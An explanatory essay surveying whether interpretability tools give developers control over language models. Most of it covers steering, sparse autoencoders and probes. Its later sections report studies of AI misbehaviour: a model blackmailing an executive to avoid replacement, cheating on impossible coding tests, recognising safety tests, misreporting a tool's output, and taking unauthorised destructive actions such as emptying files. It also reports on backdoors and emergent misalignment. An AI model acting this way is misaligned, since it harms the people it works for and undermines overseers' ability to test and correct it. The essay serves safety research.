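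How well a method detects a concept has surprisingly little to do with how well it steers. Probes were among the best at detection but close to the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* with ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco. They used 210 open-ended prompts and counted an intervention as a success if the topic word appeared in the output. They compared methods including the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer to show which words those activations favour. To steer with it, they raised the score of a word such as "yoga" and converted the scores back into activations. The tuned lens does the same after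 a learned adjustment.

The two lenses succeeded about 50 and 60 per cent of the time while the text stayed nearly as coherent as usual. They beat autoencoders, probes and ordinary steering vectors, but not prompting. The test suits the lenses because it looks for a particular word, and a lens works by raising a word's score. Lenses are less useful for anything that isn't tied to a few words. For example, Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens to make a model write in French. The probes again detected every topic with 100 per cent accuracy on new examples, but still steered poorly.

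*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, including unfamiliar ones written to get past a model's safeguards. An ordinary probe detected them almost perfectly. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about twenty features worked on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

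### Ninety autoencoders

These comparisons don't show whether more interpretable autoencoders steer better than less interpretable ones. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each autoencoder's interpretability by how well descriptions of its features predict which texts activate those features. They calculated a steering score for each one as in AxBench.

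They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of autoencoders:

*tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) ÷ all pairs*

If three autoencoders have interpretability scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and steering scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the two scores rank two of the three pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. For the 90 real autoencoders, tau was 0.298. If ties are ignored, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

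So there is a link, but it is weak. It was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest autoencoders, with about 50 features active per token, and absent among those with 520 or more. With only 15 autoencoders at each level, the smaller of these differences may be due to chance. Because the study compares whole autoencoders, it also doesn't show whether the clearest feature within an autoencoder is the best one to steer with.

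Wang and colleagues suspected that many features simply do very little to the output, so they looked for ones that do a lot. They measured how concentrated the model's predictions are on its *k* likeliest next tokens:

*C = −(average log-probability of the k likeliest tokens)*

They amplified one feature at a time, recorded how far *C* moved in either direction, and kept the features that moved it most. This raised steering scores by 52.52 per cent on average over the best earlier method for choosing features by their output. Among the selected features, the correlation between how interpretable a feature was and how well it steered fell to about zero. A developer still needs a description to know which feature concerns coffee, but the measure that best predicted how well a feature would steer did not require knowing what the feature stands for.

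### Why a readable feature can steer badly

A feature that people can interpret may still be a poor control, partly because an autoencoder's encoder and decoder do different jobs. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and the decoder determines what turning it up adds to the residual stream. People normally interpret a feature from the texts that activate it, which tells them about the encoder, but they steer with the decoder's vector. The encoder and decoder are often related, since the decoder has to rebuild the activations the encoder read. But later layers may make little use of what the vector adds, or may use it for something the description doesn't mention.

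In a 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the company studied this problem using ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt when turned down. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", for example, three features all seemed to be about blue. The researchers chose the groups for this property, so the examples don't show how common it is.

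Sometimes the fault is in the feature's description. Ronge and colleagues examined features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using publicly available autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each layer. One feature described as "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they turned it strongly down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, described as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on photographic exposure, and turning it down kept the word "exposure" out of a passage about camera settings.

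In these three cases the steering matched what activated the feature. Someone who had looked at enough texts could have predicted the effect on "coffin", and only someone who trusted the label would have been surprised. Other features are harder to make sense of:

- One described as references to climate change was active on 96.67 per cent of all tokens.
- One described as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" alone. It did respond to "cup of poison".
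- Turning up the only tennis feature in one layer at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. At strength 2 the model wrote about tennis, then wandered off to other sports.

Ronge and colleagues also found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their descriptions. Three had identical descriptions but were active on different words and steered the model differently.

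They also found features that did what their descriptions suggested. Their main coffee feature worked in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. Features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also worked as described. The study is a collection of examples, so it doesn't show what share of features are reliable. But it does show that a developer has to test each feature before using it, as with any other steering vector.

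### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

Interpretable features have a clearer advantage when a developer lacks the data to specify what the model should do. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They chose training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 62 per cent of the time and their gender 87 per cent.

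The usual remedy is to train on examples that separate the two cues, such as female professors, but the researchers assumed that they had none. They took these steps instead:

1. Estimate how much each autoencoder feature affects the classifier's answer, using a fast approximation of activation patching.
2. Look at the features with the largest effects and judge whether each one has anything to do with the job. Most did not.
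3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

Accuracy on profession rose to 88 per cent, and agreement with gender fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. After further training on the same biased data, with the features still switched off, accuracy on profession reached 93 per cent, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

This control did depend on interpretation. The person had to recognise that a feature concerned gender, because no score computed from the biased data could have distinguished it from a feature about nursing. The task also required less of the features than AxBench did. Removing a feature only requires that the unwanted information flows through it, whereas turning one up requires later layers to produce sensible text from an unusually large value. However, the language model was very small, and the researchers had planted the bias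 and knew to look for it. Someone who didn't suspect a gender bias might have overlooked some of these features.

### Curved representations and legible models

A feature's vector defines a straight line, but some concepts don't lie along one. Several studies have found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a ring. Suppose a developer wants to move a model from Monday to Thursday. The two days are three sevenths of the ring apart, or about 154 degrees, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of the ring's radius from its centre, far from any day. Moving around the ring instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

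Manifold steering, from the interpretability company Goodfire, follows the curve ("manifold" is the mathematical term for a curve or surface like this). It requires more understanding than an ordinary steering vector because someone has to work out the curve's shape first, but the intermediate steps should correspond to states that the model normally uses.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that each direction has one meaning. Hewitt trained a steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he applies, so no single description of the vector could be right. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated task. Correct descriptions of those two vectors would not predict what their sum does. He had to search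 for all of these vectors, so ordinary features may have more consistent effects.

Developers could also train a model to be easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks became small enough for a person to follow. Changing one neuron can directly affect only a few others, which should make edits easier to target. But at a given size, models with more zeros are less capable, and the team found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

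### Going back to single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026 several of them argued that this view had been too pessimistic, including Nick Cammarata of Goodfire in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Using current AI tools, he judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something different in combination with another.

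Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and describe those neurons. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

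As with autoencoder features, describing when a neuron is active explains only part of what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons contribute to the output. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so it works like a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem to mix computing and religion, but its output has one clear function, which the automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention.

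Shone and Dunlap tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that understanding a mechanism didn't always make it easy to control. The neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent concepts related to it, so a person can follow how the model recalls the fact, but making the model get it wrong usually required changing many neurons.

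### What single neurons can be used for

The second half of the study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used models with public weights. Unlike autoencoders, probes and steering vectors, the method it tests needs no training or labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatic description, and a reading of its output vector.

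The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors, used as steering vectors, worked about as well as trained methods.

This result is better for interpretable components than the one in AxBench. A likely reason is that Shone and Dunlap considered what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, while the autoencoder descriptions had left out the effect on the output. Neurons also need no extra training, since they are already in the model. But the result doesn't show that understanding gives more control than other methods do, because the neurons only matched trained steering methods, most of which were far behind a well-written prompt in AxBench.

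Neurons offered something that prompting can't when the researchers turned to models with hidden behaviours. They used models that other researchers had deliberately given one of three faults:

- **Backdoors.** A model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Subliminal learning.** A model picks up a trait from another model's output, although the text has no visible connection with the trait.

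Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, so a neuron's meaning in the original model helped show what the training had changed. They used this to find the neurons behind the new behaviour and to build auditing methods that work from the weights, which helped an auditor find out what a model had been trained to do. The advantage should be greatest for backdoors, because someone who only talks to the model may never find the trigger.

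Their last case is unlearning. Guo and colleagues had already shown that a model can recover supposedly forgotten facts after a little retraining. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models trained by various methods to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They asked how each family of methods lowered the model's score on a test of that knowledge, and whether the model still contained the facts.

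Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting carried over to new questions, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, in that the model seems to detect a certain kind of input and change its behaviour while keeping the knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also found signs of suppression. Steering against the change that unlearning had made restored some of the forgotten material, even in languages not used to make the steering vectors. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

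## Has looking inside language models helped developers change behaviour that matters for safety?

Shone and Dunlap looked for faults that other researchers had planted. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic looked inside their own models to find what drives malicious advice, blackmail and cheating. In most of these studies, researchers found a direction that changes the behaviour but did not work out the circuit that produces it.

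### Steering a model while it trains

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can make one automatically from a written description of the trait. The vector is calculated in the usual way, as a difference of averages. Developers can then tell whether the trait is getting stronger by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the vector.

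Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during fine-tuning, to stop a trait from forming. Suppose a developer has training data full of useful answers that also flatter the user. The developer adds the flattery vector while the model trains on these answers, then removes it. Training changes the parameters only as far as it must to fit the examples, so if the vector already supplies the shift towards flattery that these answers require, the parameters don't have to. Without the vector, the parameters would have to supply that shift, and the finished model would flatter people. Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector during training did less harm to general ability than subtracting it from the finished model.

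The developer has to know a direction for flattery and how training works, but not how the model produces flattery. Even the direction may be unnecessary, because the developer could in principle give the model the same push with an instruction to flatter the user, included in the training prompts and left out later.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, counting answers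 that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

They searched for the cause in four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the prompts, and record the average activation of each of 2.1 million autoencoder features.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activation rose most.
3. Add each one to the original model and see which produce misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent. Check that subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models reduces it.
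4. Read the texts that activate the features that pass.

This left ten features. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that use role-play to get past a model's safeguards. Several others concerned sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. Bad advice is more likely to come from a nasty character than a helpful one, so training on bad advice strengthens the nasty character and everything else that character tends to do.

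In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature to a normal model caused up to 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned, and steering brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Filtering out such stories might therefore help, though a document that matches a feature didn't necessarily create it.

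OpenAI's most practical repair was further fine-tuning on good data, which did not use the toxic persona feature. In a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their original level after longer training. Anyone who had noticed the misalignment could have tried this repair without looking inside the model.

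Even the idea of a persona had a source outside the autoencoder. The reasoning model o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning when the team used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers.

The feature was more useful as an early warning. The team trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. With only 5 per cent bad data, the toxic persona feature was much more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero on the 44 prompts, but the feature was more active in it, and it had become more deceptive in other tests.

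However, the team had chosen this feature using models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick them out from the rest.

The features also explain only part of the behaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did cause errors. No single feature exactly reproduced the misbehaviour of any of the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to study circuits to find out how the features interact.

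### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied directions for emotions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without claiming that the model feels anything. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. From the result, they removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

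They first tested whether these vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an equally rated one would then win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". The researchers could have predicted much of this, because across 35 emotions, how closely a vector's activation tracked the model's preferences correlated at 0.85 with the effect of steering with it. In AxBench, by contrast, success at detecting a concept was a poor predictor of success at steering towards it.

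Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes two tests of more serious behaviour. In the first, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

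In the second test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided once a cheat had passed the tests. Adding the vector increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the text sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone looking for distress in the written reasoning would have missed those cases.

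Seeing when the vectors were active helped researchers choose which of the 171 emotions to try, but it did not let them predict every effect. Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

Anthropic suggests training models not to associate failed software tests with desperation, and including more examples of composure in the text they first learn from. The evidence for both ideas comes from steering an already trained model. Anthropic also warns that training a model to hide emotional language could leave its internal representations of emotion in place and teach it to mask them.

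### Words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the logit lens, it turns activations from an earlier layer into a list of words. It first corrects for what the layers in between usually do:

*J = average of (change in the final residual stream ÷ small change in the stream at this layer)*

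*word scores = U × normalised (J × h)*

Here *h* is the activation, and *U* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final stream into token scores. The average covers a thousand texts and all later positions, so a high score means the activation tends to make the model produce that word at some point, not necessarily next. Each word has its own direction, and the J-space consists of the activations that are sums of a few of these directions.

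In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and "spider" appeared in its J-space, though not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. These edits are stronger evidence than most steering provides, because the later steps of the computation used the new value, as in the register experiments by Shih and colleagues.

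The same edits don't change everything the model does. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the J-space also eliminated almost all multi-step reasoning but left the model's writing fluent. The researchers acknowledge that harmful behaviour might therefore bypass the J-space too if it had become routine.

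### Removing the suspicion of a test

Released versions of Sonnet 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in 180 runs of the email scenario. But early in the prompt, the J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens and ran the test again. The model's reasoning then described the scenario as a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent).

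In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion explains only part of its good behaviour. Removing 28 directions may also have disturbed its reasoning in other ways, which could account for some of the 13 cases. This kind of experiment also didn't require the J-lens. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting one evaluation-awareness vector from the same model raised measured misalignment from 0 to 8 per cent.

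These edits made the model behave worse, as intended. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave in real use needs a test that the model doesn't recognise as a test. Developers can instead rewrite the scenario to look more realistic, which requires no access to the internals, but this gets harder as models improve at telling tests from real use.

### Training on reflections that nobody asks for

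The J-space account also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of words it might produce, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change how it behaves when nobody asks. The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped each at a random point.
2. They added a question asking it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing to do next.
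3. The model wrote an answer with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.
4. They removed the principles and fine-tuned the model on the reflections alone, not on its behaviour in the tasks.

They then tested honesty without asking for reflection. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead, and the model had to report on its progress. In the other, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). Finally, the researchers removed the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection that training had strengthened, and scored both models again.

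| Test | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, the gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all the improvement depended on these directions. In the hidden-aim test, the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have depended on something else.

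Of these cases, this one best supports the claim that understanding led to control. The method relies on a surprising prediction, and researchers would have had less reason to try it without the J-space account. But the account was not strictly necessary. The training uses only text, and researchers had already shown that training on written reasoning can improve a model's answers even when the model no longer writes the reasoning out. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest reports might work just as well.

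### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards to report a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a case where researchers traced part of a mechanism. A software tool had returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, which suggested a deliberate lie.

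The researchers then built an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and it attended more to that result than to the tool's answer. So the false report did not begin as a deception, although deception features became active once the model had written it. This matters for any fix, because training a model not to lie is different from training it to rely on its tools. The graph explained one answer but did not give the researchers a way to change the behaviour.

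Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes a more direct effect on training. The company regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which features for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts were unusually active. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and researchers read the most worrying ones. In one, the model was supposed to delete some files but lacked the tool because of a bug. It emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Rewarding this could have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

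Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found in this way, but never used the features' activations directly as a training signal. Researchers used the features to decide where to look, and could then judge the problem by reading the transcript. For this purpose, a feature only has to be active at roughly the right times.

Evidence from inside the models doesn't seem to have been the deciding factor in whether Anthropic released Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The company concluded that none of the misaligned behaviour it found in Opus 4.6 was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment. It limited access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

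### What a direction leaves unexplained

Researchers who work with directions for refusal, personas and emotions know more than someone who trains a model by trial and error, because they can often say what a direction represents and test its effect. But they don't know the steps that activate the direction or turn it into behaviour. Their partial knowledge is enough to raise or lower the rate of blackmail in a set scenario, though often not to predict which way a change will push the model's behaviour in other situations.

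The work on Mythos Preview shows that the effects of steering can be hard to predict. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions that users had not authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's code. Anthropic's researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. Steering with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and steering with vectors for negative emotions made them less likely. A developer who knew that desperation made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cheat might have expected the opposite.

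Features that represent breaking a rule were harder still to use. Strengthening them made the model more likely to break the rule in some contexts, but in others it drew attention to the violation, and the model became cautious or refused. Both effects fit the feature's description, so a developer would need to know more about the mechanism to predict which one will occur. The researchers had some success tracing the destructive behaviour to training data that rewarded it, but found it difficult to trace the changes during training to any general internal mechanism.

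## What do these cases imply for interpretability's value to alignment?

Unexpected results like those from steering Mythos Preview matter for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Some people who work on alignment conclude from these results that they need a much deeper understanding of models, some that the search for mechanisms is a mistake, and others that partial understanding is enough as long as it solves practical problems.

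### The case for deep understanding

Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), starts from a remark by his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. Someone growing a plant chooses the species, water and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, AI developers choose a network's design and training data, but not the mechanisms that form inside it. Amodei concludes that developers can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out.

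Testing a model's behaviour is least reliable for detecting deception. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on them. He thinks the debate about deceptive AI is so polarised partly because researchers can't catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought, so people argue from theory about what training might produce. He also says developers can find jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only by trying them, but might be able to block them systematically if they could look inside the model.

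Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. Developers would scan the model, treat the problem and scan again, as doctors do with MRI. In April 2025 he expected this to work within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic still relied on researchers reading transcripts to judge what its features had flagged.

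In forum comments, Olah suggests looking for deception before it becomes common, in smaller models or at earlier stages of training. Researchers could check the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a deceptive answer, a hundred sampled answers would include one only about 10 per cent of the time, but someone reading the scores could see the possibility without sampling any answers. Olah also suggests supervising some models less closely to find the conditions under which a model that had behaved well turns against its overseers.

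Olah doesn't assume that deep understanding is achievable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes him as saying that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is more hopeful, and points to the simple circuits researchers have found in transformers whose weights are mostly zero. One of its arguments for full understanding is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

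### The case against looking for mechanisms

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) replies that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components that each affect the others slightly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

They also note that an advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would compress the model by more than a billion to one. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Compression also keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

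Their other argument is the field's record:

- Saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of a picture a network relied on. A 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
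- In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When the team changed the format of the task slightly, those components explained less of the result.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down method, representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, as steering vectors do. They say they and others have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. In their view, developers can set a safety objective and train or adjust the model's representations to meet it, without finding a circuit.

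The argument from size depends on one person having to grasp an explanation of the whole model. Researchers usually want to explain a single behaviour, and a computer can search millions of short descriptions for the ones that matter. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. When Gross and colleagues used the mechanism to shorten their proofs, the guarantees got weaker, because small effects missing from the explanation could add up. But top-down methods have this problem too. A steering vector is an even shorter description of a behaviour than a circuit, and the vectors Braun and colleagues tested moved about a third of inputs the wrong way.

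### The case for judging by practical results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he now thinks the most ambitious version of that goal is probably dead. The team recommends choosing a real goal, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers, and then a "proxy task" that can be measured in today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complicated ones only when those fail.

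Stephen Casper made an earlier version of this argument in 2023, when he was a doctoral student at MIT. In a series of posts, he argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether engineers can use them to solve real problems. The DeepMind team names him as an influence on its thinking.

The team's main example is the steering vector that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise tests. The team says Anthropic used the vector "for control, not understanding". Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

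The team also criticises its own research. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, but never knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. It learned more when it predicted that probes built from autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, then tested them and found that they mostly didn't.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team therefore tells researchers to keep checking whether a task still tracks the real goal.

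### Can developers trust control beyond their tests?

Sonnet 4.5's results support Amodei's argument. The model scored zero for misalignment partly because it recognised the tests. Good behaviour in tests that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, so Anthropic would have learned little from more tests of the same kind.

Researchers test explanations on a limited number of cases, so more than one explanation may fit. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In 2023, researchers explained the algorithm such networks had learned. Others argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. Explaining these small networks took three attempts even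 though their tasks have exact rules, so the first convincing explanation of honesty in a large model will probably need revising too.

Some explanations have correctly predicted behaviour beyond the cases they were based on. Yona and colleagues used their explanation to design inputs that disrupted LLaMA-2 even though no word was repeated in them, and Taufeeque and colleagues predicted when a Sokoban agent would take the longer route. In both cases the researchers knew a large part of the model's algorithm. Nobody knows as much about the computation that determines whether a large model deceives someone.

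The pragmatic answer is to combine several imperfect methods. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He also said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he calls simple and boring.

Control may also last without any knowledge of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had removed material about biological threats from its training data. The model remained resistant to learning such material even after the developers trained it on that material for 10,000 steps. Removing data works for dangerous knowledge because developers can identify the relevant documents, but it's less clear what they would remove to prevent deception. The case for deep understanding is therefore strongest for faults that a model could hide from its testers, and weaker for missing knowledge or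 an unwanted style.

### Can researchers understand large models?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that networks reason in steps small enough for people to follow. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says the view that interpretability is impossible comes from a supposed conflict between how well a model works and how easy it is to understand. It recommends judging claims one at a time instead of dismissing the field.

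In October 2026, Cammarata offered new evidence that networks are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Researchers had taken a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He says neurons often start with one meaning and gain related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself".

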